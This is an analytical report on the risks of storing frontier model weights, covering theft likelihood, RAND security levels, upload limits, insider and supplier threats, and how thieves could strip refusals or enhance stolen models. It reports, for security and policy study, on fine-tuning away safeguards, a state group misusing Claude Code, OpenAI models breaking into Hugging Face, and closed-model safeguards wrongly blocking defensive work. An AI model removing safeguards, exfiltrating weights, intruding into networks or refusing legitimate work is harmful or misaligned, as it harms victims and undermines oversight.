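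Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists the drawbacks of retiring a model: users lose a model they value, researchers can no longer study it, and there are possible risks to safety and to the welfare of the models themselves. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. Safety researchers also have a reason to keep old checkpoints, because deleting them destroys evidence if Apollo Research is right that warning signs can appear in early checkpoints and then vanish.

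Storing a retired model costs very little because it only needs space on a drive. Häggström recounts in *On model weight preservation* that Anthropic retires models because the cost of offering them to the public grows with the number available. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the commitment to preserve weights a small, low-cost step and assumed that Anthropic was already preserving them.

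The security risk could matter more. At the earlier illustrative figure of a 2% chance of theft each year, a company that keeps its weights for twenty years has about a 33% chance of losing a copy. With the better security in that example, at 0.2% a year, the chance is about 4%. The company could probably protect an archived copy better still, since nobody needs to run the model. It could store the encrypted file offline and split the key among several people so that none of them could open it alone.

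Anthropic's commitment also allows the company to delete some dangerous files. It covers models that the company has released or used significantly, which apparently excludes most intermediate checkpoints and versions made only for testing. If Heron's makers had made the same promise, they could still destroy the model after finding that it had crossed the threshold, as long as they hadn't yet used it much. Once their staff had relied on it for six weeks, deleting it would break the promise.

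Mowshowitz worries about the opposite problem, that the weights might disappear along with Anthropic. He suggests arranging for someone else to look after them if the company fails, until it is safe to publish them. That would make the models less likely to be lost, but the new holder would also have to keep the weights from being stolen.

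## How likely is it that a frontier model's weights will be stolen or leaked?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025, and none seems to have come to light since. The LLaMA and miqu weights did leak, but nobody had to break into Meta or Mistral to get them, because both companies had already given copies to outsiders.

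On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He requested data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get at their weights, and details of their defences. He warned that China could wipe out America's lead in AI with one click by stealing an advanced model, as Alper reported for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. The companies didn't immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment, and no reply to Khanna seems to have become public. He was still pressing them in early December, when he told a hearing on China and AI that "AI companies will not regulate themselves", according to EdexLive's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving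 AI*.

Alper also wrote that there are only a few known cases in which malicious actors stole weights, which is slightly more than none. The counts may differ because some include leaks, or because they use different standards of proof.

Thieves have taken secrets other than model weights from AI companies. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the US Justice Department, he had spent about a year copying confidential files on the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to his personal account. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from staff discussions. OpenAI told its employees that April, but the public learned of it only when the New York Times reported it in July 2024. According to the newspaper, the hacker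 didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

### What a clean record shows

If thefts become public, the lack of known thefts means the 50% figure in the earlier table is almost certainly too high. Suppose five companies have each held models worth stealing for three years, or 15 company-years in total. If each company had a 50% chance of losing its weights in any given year, the chance that none would have lost them is 0.5^15, or about 1 in 33,000.

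The record is much less informative about lower theft rates. At 2% per company per year, the chance of no theft in 15 company-years is 0.98^15, or about 74%. At 0.2% it is about 97%. A clean record would be unsurprising at either rate, though the two imply very different risks over the life of a model.

A clean public record is even weaker evidence of a low theft rate if some thefts stay secret. One common statistical test rejects any rate that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The test would reject rates above about 18% per company per year if every theft became public, but only rates above about 90% if one theft in five did.

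Whether a theft becomes public depends mostly on the thief. A criminal gang would probably demand a ransom and threaten to publish the weights, and a prankster would post them on a message board. An intelligence service would keep quiet, since the model is worth more if its owner doesn't know it was stolen. The public record is therefore fairly good evidence that criminals haven't been stealing frontier weights, but poor evidence about governments. The company might also notice a theft without announcing it, as OpenAI did with its smaller breach.

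The record also comes from years when models were less valuable to steal. Models that may be able to break into well-defended networks are new, and they give attackers a new reason to steal weights. On the other hand, companies guard their weights better than they did in 2023. An estimate of the chance of future theft therefore has to consider who might try and what would stop them.

### RAND's five security levels

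Most discussions of this risk use a scale from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report, which draws on interviews with experts in security, AI and national defence, sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind an operation. It then describes five levels of security, each of which should probably stop the matching class of attacker and those below it.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
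|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading hacking organisations, mostly state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

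The same agency can appear in either of the last two rows, depending on how badly it wants the model. A company at the fourth level could be safe while its model is one of hundreds of targets, but unsafe a year later because the model has improved and a government has made it a top priority.

RAND listed 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights, in nine groups. An attacker might run their own software on the company's machines, use stolen logins, or defeat or bypass the system that controls access. They might exploit weaknesses specific to AI software, intercept data, or enter a building. They might also go through a supplier, or recruit or threaten an employee. RAND gave past examples of many of these attacks from other industries.

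The experts then judged how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method. These are informed opinions, because there was no list of attempts to steal model weights from which to calculate success rates. Partly because of these judgments, one of RAND's main recommendations is to keep few copies of the weights and give few people access to them. Each extra copy on a researcher's machine is another place where any of the 38 methods might work.

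The scale may already be a little out of date, because it measures attackers in people and dollars, and AI can let attackers do more with the same amount of both. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* recounts an example from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026. In September 2025, the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulating its Claude Code tool to try to break into about 30 targets around the world, and a few of the attempts succeeded. If ten people with such tools can do the work of fifty, a company that reached the third level in 2024 may have fallen below it without changing anything.

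### The levels companies have reached

Companies rarely say where they fall on RAND's scale, so outsiders mostly have to infer their level. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, put its fictional leading company at about the second level, a level that wouldn't keep out a serious criminal group.

Anthropic gave a fairly detailed account of its security in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections called ASL-3. It listed more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorise access to the weights. The company aimed to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not governments that specifically target it or sophisticated insiders. That sounds like RAND's third security level, except that it excludes sophisticated insiders, though RAND didn't make the comparison.

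OpenAI has also tightened its security. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company kept some technology on offline computers, checked fingerprints at certain doors, and blocked internet connections unless someone approved them. In its safety framework, Google DeepMind recommends RAND security levels for models with particular abilities, but that isn't evidence that the company has reached those levels.

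No leading developer seems to have claimed the fifth level. RAND's researchers thought reaching it would take years and require help from government security agencies. For example, a company would have to disconnect the machines holding its weights from ordinary networks and let data leave them only through a narrow, checked channel. It would also need a way to make sure that a hostile government had not tampered with its hardware before delivery. The SL5 Task Force, a group of security specialists, has been working out what such a data centre would require, so that companies have a design ready before they need one.

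This preparation matters because some of the measures are hard to add later. A company can change its login rules within a week, but it can't easily rebuild a data centre with thousands of chips already running in it. The measures would also slow research. Researchers at a fifth-level site couldn't copy a checkpoint to a convenient machine or quickly install a new software package, so a competitor who skipped these measures would move faster.

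### Limits on outgoing data

One of the more practical defences is to limit how fast data can leave the building that holds the weights, because the weights are so large. Heron's file is one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. With a limit of 100 megabits a second, copying the whole file out takes about 22 hours. With a limit of one megabit a second, it takes about 93 days.

A limit on how fast data can leave the system works even if an attacker has defeated every other defense, as long as they can't change the limit itself. A physical limit in the hardware is therefore better than a software setting that someone with a stolen administrator login could change. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had put preliminary limits on outbound data rates in place and expected to lower them until a thief would have great difficulty getting the weights out before anyone noticed.

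A company can work within a low upload limit because a model's useful output is small compared with the model. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made this argument in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). Sam Altman said in February 2024 that OpenAI was generating about 100 billion words a day. At six bytes a word, that is about 600 gigabytes, so its entire service would have taken nearly two days to send out as much data as Heron contains. If 50 data centres shared the work equally, each would send 12 gigabytes a day. A thief who could hide stolen data in 1% of one centre's traffic would need about 23 years to copy Heron.

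That calculation is optimistic for the defender. A thief can shrink the file by quantising it, which might halve the time, and can steal different parts from several data centres at once. Companies also generate far more text now than in 2024, so the allowance has to be larger. Every developer needs a fast way to copy a new model's weights to all the data centres that will run it, and that channel needs its own protection, such as encryption and approval from more than one person.

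The delay helps only if someone is watching for theft. Ninety-three days gives a security team that checks its logs every morning plenty of time to detect one, but Ding copied Google's files for about a year. The limits also don't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive, and they don't protect a company's training methods, which may fit in a few pages of text.

### Insiders, suppliers and shared data centres

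According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic's prospectus named governments, hackers working for them, and company insiders among those who might try to steal from the company. It also warned that bad actors could try to get jobs there under a false identity, and that outsiders could pressure staff to share sensitive data. Companies routinely disclose many risks before selling shares, so these warnings don't show that Anthropic has found a spy.

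The worry about false identities is realistic, though. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American security-training company, disclosed that a software engineer it had hired was a North Korean using a stolen American identity. He had passed the interviews and a background check. KnowBe4 caught him when the laptop it had sent him began loading malicious software.

Insider theft is especially hard for AI companies to prevent because so many employees need to work with the model. Requiring two people to approve access makes it harder for one person to steal the weights. It also protects employees, since there is less point in threatening someone who can't open the file alone. Restricting access to a handful of people would make research difficult, and a government could still threaten the family of someone who had access.

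Attackers can also get in through a developer's suppliers. In 2020 Russian state hackers hid malicious code in a routine update from SolarWinds, an American maker of network management software. The update went out from March onwards, but its victims, including several US government departments, did not find out until December. AI developers depend on a lot of outside software, much of it written by volunteers, and on chips that pass through many hands before they arrive.

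Weights could also be stolen or leaked from the data centers where developers rent chips. NDTV Profit notes that Anthropic relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing, and that the large cloud providers compete with it through their own models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes the Wall Street Journal on Anthropic's commitments, which include $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and up to $86 billion to rent chips from the smaller firms Nscale and Lambda. Anthropic has also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, which makes the rival model Grok, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

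These contracts don't show where Anthropic keeps its weights, and some of the rented chips may be for research on smaller models. But the chips that run a model must together hold all its weights, so any rented site that trains or serves the newest Claude has a copy at that time. The site owner's technicians can reach the machines, and a hacker who gets into the owner's network is a step closer to the customer's. SpaceXAI has a commercial reason not to spy on a customer who pays it billions of dollars, but that doesn't protect the weights if someone else breaks into SpaceXAI.

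Each site that holds the weights adds to the risk. If a company keeps them at six sites, and each site has an independent 0.5% chance of losing them in a year, the chance of at least one loss that year is about 3%. Encrypting the weights and using the protected processors described earlier would reduce the risk from a landlord's access, if those protections hold up at this scale.

### Anthropic's account of November 2026

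The most recent detailed account of a developer's security is an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 30 November 2026, which also announced a delay to the company's next training run. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, to make the weights and underlying technology harder for hackers to steal. The company plans to move more of its research into similar environments, which would also help protect training methods that limits on outgoing data can't protect. It is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, partly written by Claude.

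Amodei also wrote that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. He presented this as typical of what AI tools for finding vulnerabilities were uncovering across the industry.

The 18,000 problems Anthropic found and fixed were there while it was already training and storing valuable models. Mathur's article doesn't give their severity, and most may have been trivial. The total also doesn't show how many are left. If Amodei is right that AI is finding flaws like these throughout the industry, attackers with similar tools can find them at companies that haven't looked. Replacing outside software with software written in-house removes a way in through suppliers, but fewer people will have checked the new code than have checked a widely used public package.

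Anthropic's prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month to strengthen protection against weight theft, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Amodei said that the delay was not prompted by a security incident or by any credible concern that one had occurred. All of this is the company's own account. His statement is some evidence, because a public company has a lot to lose by lying about it, but it can cover only the incidents Anthropic knows about. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that outsiders can't check either the original training date or the delay, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The post still accepts that the company did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

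Outsiders may soon be able to see more of what happens inside AI companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators embedded in the company, and Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, names METR, SecureBio and Accenture among them. They have "employee-like access" to its models. However, testing a model for dangerous abilities is different from testing whether a spy could steal it, and it isn't clear that anyone has asked the evaluators to do the second. Their access also slightly increases the number of people an intelligence service might want to recruit.

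### A rough estimate

The yearly chance that a model is stolen is roughly the chance that a capable attacker makes a serious attempt, multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Criminals should have a small chance of succeeding against a company with security around RAND's third level, so most of the risk comes from governments.

If a leading state agency has a 20% chance each year of making a serious attempt to steal Heron's weights, and an attempt would succeed half the time against third-level security, the yearly chance of theft is 10%, five times the figure used earlier. If the company reached the fourth level and cut the success rate to 10%, the yearly chance would fall to 2%. These inputs are guesses, but a 10% yearly chance is consistent with the record. Even if every theft became public, there would be about a 21% chance of seeing none at five companies over three years.

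Somebody who thinks 10% is too high would probably dispute the 20%. A government that wants a good model can train its own, or improve it using a rival's published answers, without risking the diplomatic trouble of being caught stealing. Amodei puts the gap between US and Chinese models at six to 12 months, according to Mathur, so a thief would gain a year at most in general ability. This argument is reasonable for an ordinary model but weaker for the first model to cross a threshold, because an intelligence service may most want a few months with an ability that nobody else has and that defenders haven't prepared for. Heron's makers should therefore probably assume a higher chance of theft than the past record suggests, particularly in the months just after training.

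## Could thieves do anything dangerous with stolen weights?

A thief who copies Heron's weights has a one-terabyte file. The earlier calculation put his chance of being able to use it at 50%, but that was a placeholder. The real figure depends on whether he also has software that fits the model's architecture, chips with enough memory to run it, a way around the refusals the company trained into it, and the skill to turn its answers into damage.

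### Software and chips

Free programs such as vLLM already run published models like Mistral's. Heron's architecture is secret, so the thief may have to work it out from the weights and write some of the code himself. If he spent weeks inside the company's network, he could probably take the code too, because it is a much smaller file than the weights.

Chips are a harder limit. Mistral Large 4, which is about Heron's size, has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which only 52 billion are "active", according to Mistral's documentation. The model sends each token through about 5% of its network, which makes it fast for its size. But the next token may need a different part, so the server has to hold all the weights in memory.

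ApX's *Mistral Large 3*, a hardware calculator for an older and smaller Mistral model, lists NVIDIA's H200 chip at 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes.

| Bytes per parameter | Size of Mistral Large 4 | Memory left on one eight-chip server |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,100 GB | None (it needs at least two servers) |
| 1 | 1,050 GB | 78 GB |
| ½ | 525 GB | 603 GB |

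At one byte per parameter, the weights just fit on one server, but the server also needs working memory for every token in every conversation it handles. ApX estimates 352 kilobytes per token for Mistral Large 3. If Large 4 needs about the same, the remaining 78 gigabytes would hold roughly 200,000 tokens, enough for one very long document or about 25 conversations of 8,000 tokens. ApX also counts only 90% of a chip's memory as usable, and by that rule the weights don't fit on one server.

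The thief would therefore probably rent a second server or compress the file further, which would make the model somewhat less accurate. Mistral published a compressed version of Large 3 that runs on a single server with eight H100s, the H200's predecessor.

A server like this costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, but cloud companies rent them out by the hour. Mistral charges $2.10 for a million tokens of Large 4's output, so running the model on a busy server presumably doesn't cost much more than that. Training is far more expensive, and somebody who steals a finished model skips it. Mistral trained Large 3 on 3,000 H200s, equivalent to 375 eight-chip servers, according to NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*.

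### Refusals

Heron's makers would try to stop customers from misusing it by training it to refuse dangerous requests and by running separate programs that filter out dangerous questions and answers. These filters would not stop a thief. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* calls them trivial to disable for anyone who controls the model.

The trained refusals are part of the weights, but a thief can train them away, which costs very little compared with making the model. Researchers at OpenAI did this to one of their own models and brought its refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0%, while its scores on general benchmarks held up. *Open Technical Problems* concludes that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, so developers can only hope to make the process laborious. People already do this to published models. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000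 models under the search term "abliterated", meaning that somebody has removed their refusals, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A thief who found one of the helpful-only snapshots that companies keep during training wouldn't need to remove any refusals.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data should last longer, since thieves can't extract what the model never learned. Filtering out whole fields of science seems to hold up fairly well, according to *Open Technical Problems*, but OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology material in one model's training data and saw no obvious effect. Filtering is also awkward to apply to hacking, because network attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

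A thief with his own copy of Heron would also escape supervision, because nobody at the company that made it would see his requests. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that somebody had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned the accounts. It could do this because customers' requests pass through its servers, as CBS News points out.

### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

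The best test of what a thief could do with stolen weights is a study OpenAI ran before publishing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumed an attacker much like a well-funded thief. The attacker had the weights, knew a lot about machine learning, could collect specialist data, and had a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not have trained such a model from scratch.

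The researchers then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own training software. After removing the model's refusals, they trained one version on biology questions and taught it to use a web browser better. They trained another on 264 hacking puzzles like those in student competitions, where the solver breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text.

The biology version improved a lot, partly because it had stopped refusing. It was good at answering written questions but still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat OpenAI's o3, a stronger model whose weights the company had not released, by one point on one test and did worse on the others. In separate tests by SecureBio, a biological-risk non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average.

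The hacking version barely improved. The researchers tested it in five simulated computer networks and, like o3, it failed in all of them unless they gave it hints. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early, not because it lacked hacking knowledge.

OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving real help to novices who want to make a known biological threat. Its safety advisory group concluded that the altered gpt-oss was below the threshold too, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI then published gpt-oss. The company had a commercial interest in finding the model below the threshold, but it published enough of its method for outsiders to criticise.

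This is good evidence that a thief with a million dollars can't turn a model well below a threshold into one above it, at least with 2025 methods. Wallace and colleagues admit that they may have missed some of the model's abilities, because their training data were limited and their tools were simple. Their results are much weaker evidence about Heron, which may already be at the threshold, in which case a thief would only have to remove its refusals. The 0% score on simulated networks is also out of date, since OpenAI's models have now broken into a real company, Hugging Face.

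### One server or a thousand

The study also gives a way to compare a criminal group with a government by how many times each could run the model, since a model that fails at a task may succeed after repeated tries. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results and estimated that the model would need about 367 tries at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them.

Suppose that Heron needs 367 tries to get into a network, that each takes an hour, and that one server can run ten at a time. A criminal group with one server would take about a day and a half per target, while a state with 1,000 servers could get through 27 targets every hour. The state could also run Heron in its own data centres, whereas criminals renting chips risk the owner noticing what they are running.

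The comparison makes both of them look more capable than they are. Hundreds of failed break-ins are easy to detect, and Wallace and colleagues thought this would deter attackers who want to stay hidden on live systems. Detection wouldn't matter to an attacker who can work in private, for instance by searching published code for flaws.

RAND assumed that criminal syndicates could spend up to $1 million on an operation, which would cover renting a server for a long time. One server may be enough for a gang that wants a ransom, because it only has to get into one hospital. Thousands of servers matter more to an attacker who wants to hit a whole country's infrastructure at once, or to use Heron for years of weapons research. A criminal group with Heron is dangerous if the model is good enough for one attack to do great harm, while a state can also do great harm by running a slightly less capable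 model on an enormous scale.

### Can a model make a novice dangerous?

Skill is the requirement that has been studied most carefully, at least in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The companies' safety classifiers were switched off, which makes the trial more relevant to theft.

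For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus and received training only in safety and how to use AI models. The study mainly measured how many would complete the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

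The models did help a little with some things. In the group using them, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. People with AI models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

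This doesn't prove that AI models are useless to a would-be bioterrorist. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the central sequence, the top of the range was 2.35, which would raise a 6.6% success rate to about 15%. Most novices would still fail, but the increase would be worrying if thousands of people were trying.

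Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The models date from mid-2025, and nobody had fine-tuned them for the work. On the other hand, the laboratory was already fully equipped, while a real novice would have to find the materials and set up the lab.

The bigger problem with applying the trial to weight theft is that its participants don't represent everyone who might steal a frontier model. A hacking gang may know no biology, so the results might apply fairly well to it. But they provide almost no evidence about what a government could do if it stole the weights and gave them to trained virologists, who can spot a wrong DNA sequence and know what to ask next.

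Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers too often leave such assumptions unstated. He proposes that before running any test, they describe the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The trial's novices would score low on nearly all of these and a state weapons programme would score high on all of them, so a result for one is a poor guide to the other.

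There is little evidence about the stronger group. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help state programmes with moderate resources to develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's tests could no longer show that the model wouldn't help them, which is different from finding that it would, and Anthropic expected a clear answer to be even harder to get for the next threshold. A company deciding how well to guard a near-threshold model therefore has reason to assume that a skilled thief could use it.

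### Why steal a model that is nearly free?

A sceptic can accept all this and still doubt that theft adds much, because a thief who waited a few months could download an equally capable model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap was 8 points on its index of general ability, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

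This objection lowers the earlier estimate of expected harm. That estimate was $240 million for keeping Heron for five years at a 2% yearly chance of theft. But if anyone can download an equally capable model four months after Heron is finished, only a theft in those four months gives the thief anything new. The chance of that is about 0.7%, which reduces the expected harm to about $17 million.

The smaller figure should not be very reassuring, because it measures only the harm that theft adds. If Heron can break into well-defended networks and a free model can do the same in the spring, everyone will have that ability, and guarding Heron will have delayed the problem by four months.

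Four months is also an average over many kinds of task. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Open models trailed by about seven months on a test of understanding photographs of half-built furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In other areas there may be no gap. According to CBS News, the Chinese company Moonshot AI says its open model Kimi K3 is weaker overall than the best American models but beat some of them at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Nobody outside the companies knows the gap for the abilities that matter most here, because developers don't publish their most sensitive tests in full.

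Rivals can also get some of a model's ability without stealing its weights, by training their own models on its answers (distillation). On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale since late 2024: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said that Moonshot had used 18 American models. They also said that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure left out the cost of data obtained this way, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

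These are one government's accusations against its main rival. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed them as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment. But American companies probably can't stop the practice. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* explains that developers can buy logs of conversations that ordinary customers had with a model, so there is no suspicious account to block.

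Distillation isn't a full substitute for theft. Outsiders can't distil Heron before its release, because they can't use it yet, so they would have to steal it. After release, they get only the answers that its refusals and filters don't block, and those safeguards should be strictest on the most dangerous subjects. Someone with the weights can get the blocked answers too. Dario Amodei, in a post on Anthropic's website, says that distillation can bring Chinese companies to within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. His company loses money when rivals copy its models, but the claim fits Epoch AI's estimate reasonably well.

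### The case for open weights, and a threshold

Some companies think wide access to powerful models is good. If they are right, perhaps a stolen copy is less alarming than it sounds. On 24 July 2026 a group of them published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. The letter had 25 companies behind it on the first day (Lichtenberg, 2026), 77 three days later (PPC Land), and 235, including OpenAI, by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

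The signatories' case for open models is partly economic. They say open models are cheaper, let small companies compete, and keep customers who run their own copy from being locked in to one supplier. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or software that would benefit. On safety, they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models that are about as good, and that people find more of a model's flaws when many can examine it. They add that closed models aren't safe by default, because somebody can breach them and they can fail in ways outsiders don't see. They concede that nobody can control weights after publication.

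Hugging Face's experience supports them. When it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models, the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News.

Amodei replied three days after the letter. He denied that Anthropic had ever asked for a ban on open weights, agreed with much of the economic case, and called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. But he doubted that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology. An attacker with a good enough model might make a pandemic virus quickly from materials that are easy to get, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years at best.

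Whether or not the letter is right about publication, its argument doesn't carry over well to theft, because it depends on defenders having the same models as attackers. When a company publishes its weights, hospitals and banks can use the model to look for holes in their own networks as soon as criminals can. If a spy steals Heron before release, the hospitals and banks won't have it, and may not even know that a model with those abilities exists.

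Four months can therefore matter a lot at a threshold. If Heron is the first model that can break into well-defended networks, nobody will have prepared for it. The open-weight gap might also be longer than average then, because a developer might decide not to publish its next open model if it turned out to be that dangerous.

How much the extra months help depends on what defenders can do with them. In computer security, defenders can do a great deal. A company that kept Heron safe for four months could use it to find flaws in widely used software and get them fixed before the free models caught up. A thief with a copy would be exploiting the same flaws in the meantime. In biology, if Amodei is right about how slow defence is, four months would not be enough for much preparation. Keeping Heron's weights safe would then make a lasting difference only if other developers also held back models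 with the same ability.

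## Does a stored model become more dangerous as methods improve?

The earlier five-year estimates put the harm from a stolen Heron at $10 billion whether the thief took it in the first year or the fifth. That can't be quite right, because people keep finding new ways to get more out of the same weights.

### Ways to improve a finished model

A post-training enhancement is anything that makes a trained model more capable without training a new one from scratch. Suppose that Heron, just after pretraining, can find a flaw in a program but can't use it to get into a network. Its makers, or a thief, could try several enhancements to give it that ability.

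Someone with the stored model could fine-tune it, which means briefly continuing its training on a small set of chosen examples, such as records of successful break-ins. They could also put the base model through reinforcement learning that rewards attacks that work. Both methods adjust the weights, so each produces a new file.

Other methods do not change the file. Heron's user could connect the model to tools, such as a web browser or a program that scans networks. He could write agent software, also called a scaffold or harness, which runs the model in a loop, keeps notes on what it has tried and splits a long job into parts. He could write better prompts, for instance by including a few solved examples. Or he could use more computation each time he runs the model, by letting it reason for longer or by generating fifty answers and keeping the best.

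Someone with the weights can do all of this, but paying customers can do only the parts that the company's service allows.

### The 2023 estimate

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made the first systematic estimate of how much these methods are worth. They had to compare gains on very different tests, and ten points on a maths test may be worth more or less than ten points on a test of facts. So they asked how much extra training computation would have produced the same gain:

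compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the computation needed to train a model that performs equally well without the enhancement.

One of their examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its makers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, maths and dates. Training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation, so the tools improved performance on these tests as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training computation would have. The fine-tuning took only about 0.1% as much computation as the original training.

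In another example, a small model wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a copy of it, fine-tuned to judge solutions, picked the best. Together they beat an ordinary fine-tuned model that had taken 26 times as much computation to train, but running them took about 200 times as much computation.

Most of the enhancements studied had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. The one-off cost of fine-tuning was typically under 1% of the cost of training, and sometimes under 0.01%. Many people who could not afford to train Heron could therefore afford to improve it.

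These numbers are very rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their data from other researchers' papers. Those researchers may have picked tests that favoured their methods. Some of the large models in the comparisons were badly trained for their size, which makes the enhancement look better than it was. A high gain can also mean that extra training hardly helps on that test. One of their formulas gave a gain of 1.2 million on a maths benchmark, and they considered some of its results implausibly high.

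The gains can also be narrow, as with a calculator, which helps only with arithmetic, and they probably don't multiply when somebody combines several enhancements for the same task. Davidson and colleagues trusted the overall pattern more than any single figure. The cost estimates may also be out of date, because developers now get so much of their progress from post-training that they probably spend far more than 1% on it.

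### Newer measurements

Most of the 2023 estimates come from comparing a small enhanced model with a larger plain one. Keeping the same model and changing only what people do with it is more informative.

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested how much an imaginary attacker could improve Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model, with no outside help and eight hours on one H100 chip, which costs less than $36. On 36 hacking puzzles from a competition for high-school students, the model solved 58% in a single attempt with its standard software. The best use of that budget raised the share solved to over 80%, a relative increase of more than 40%.

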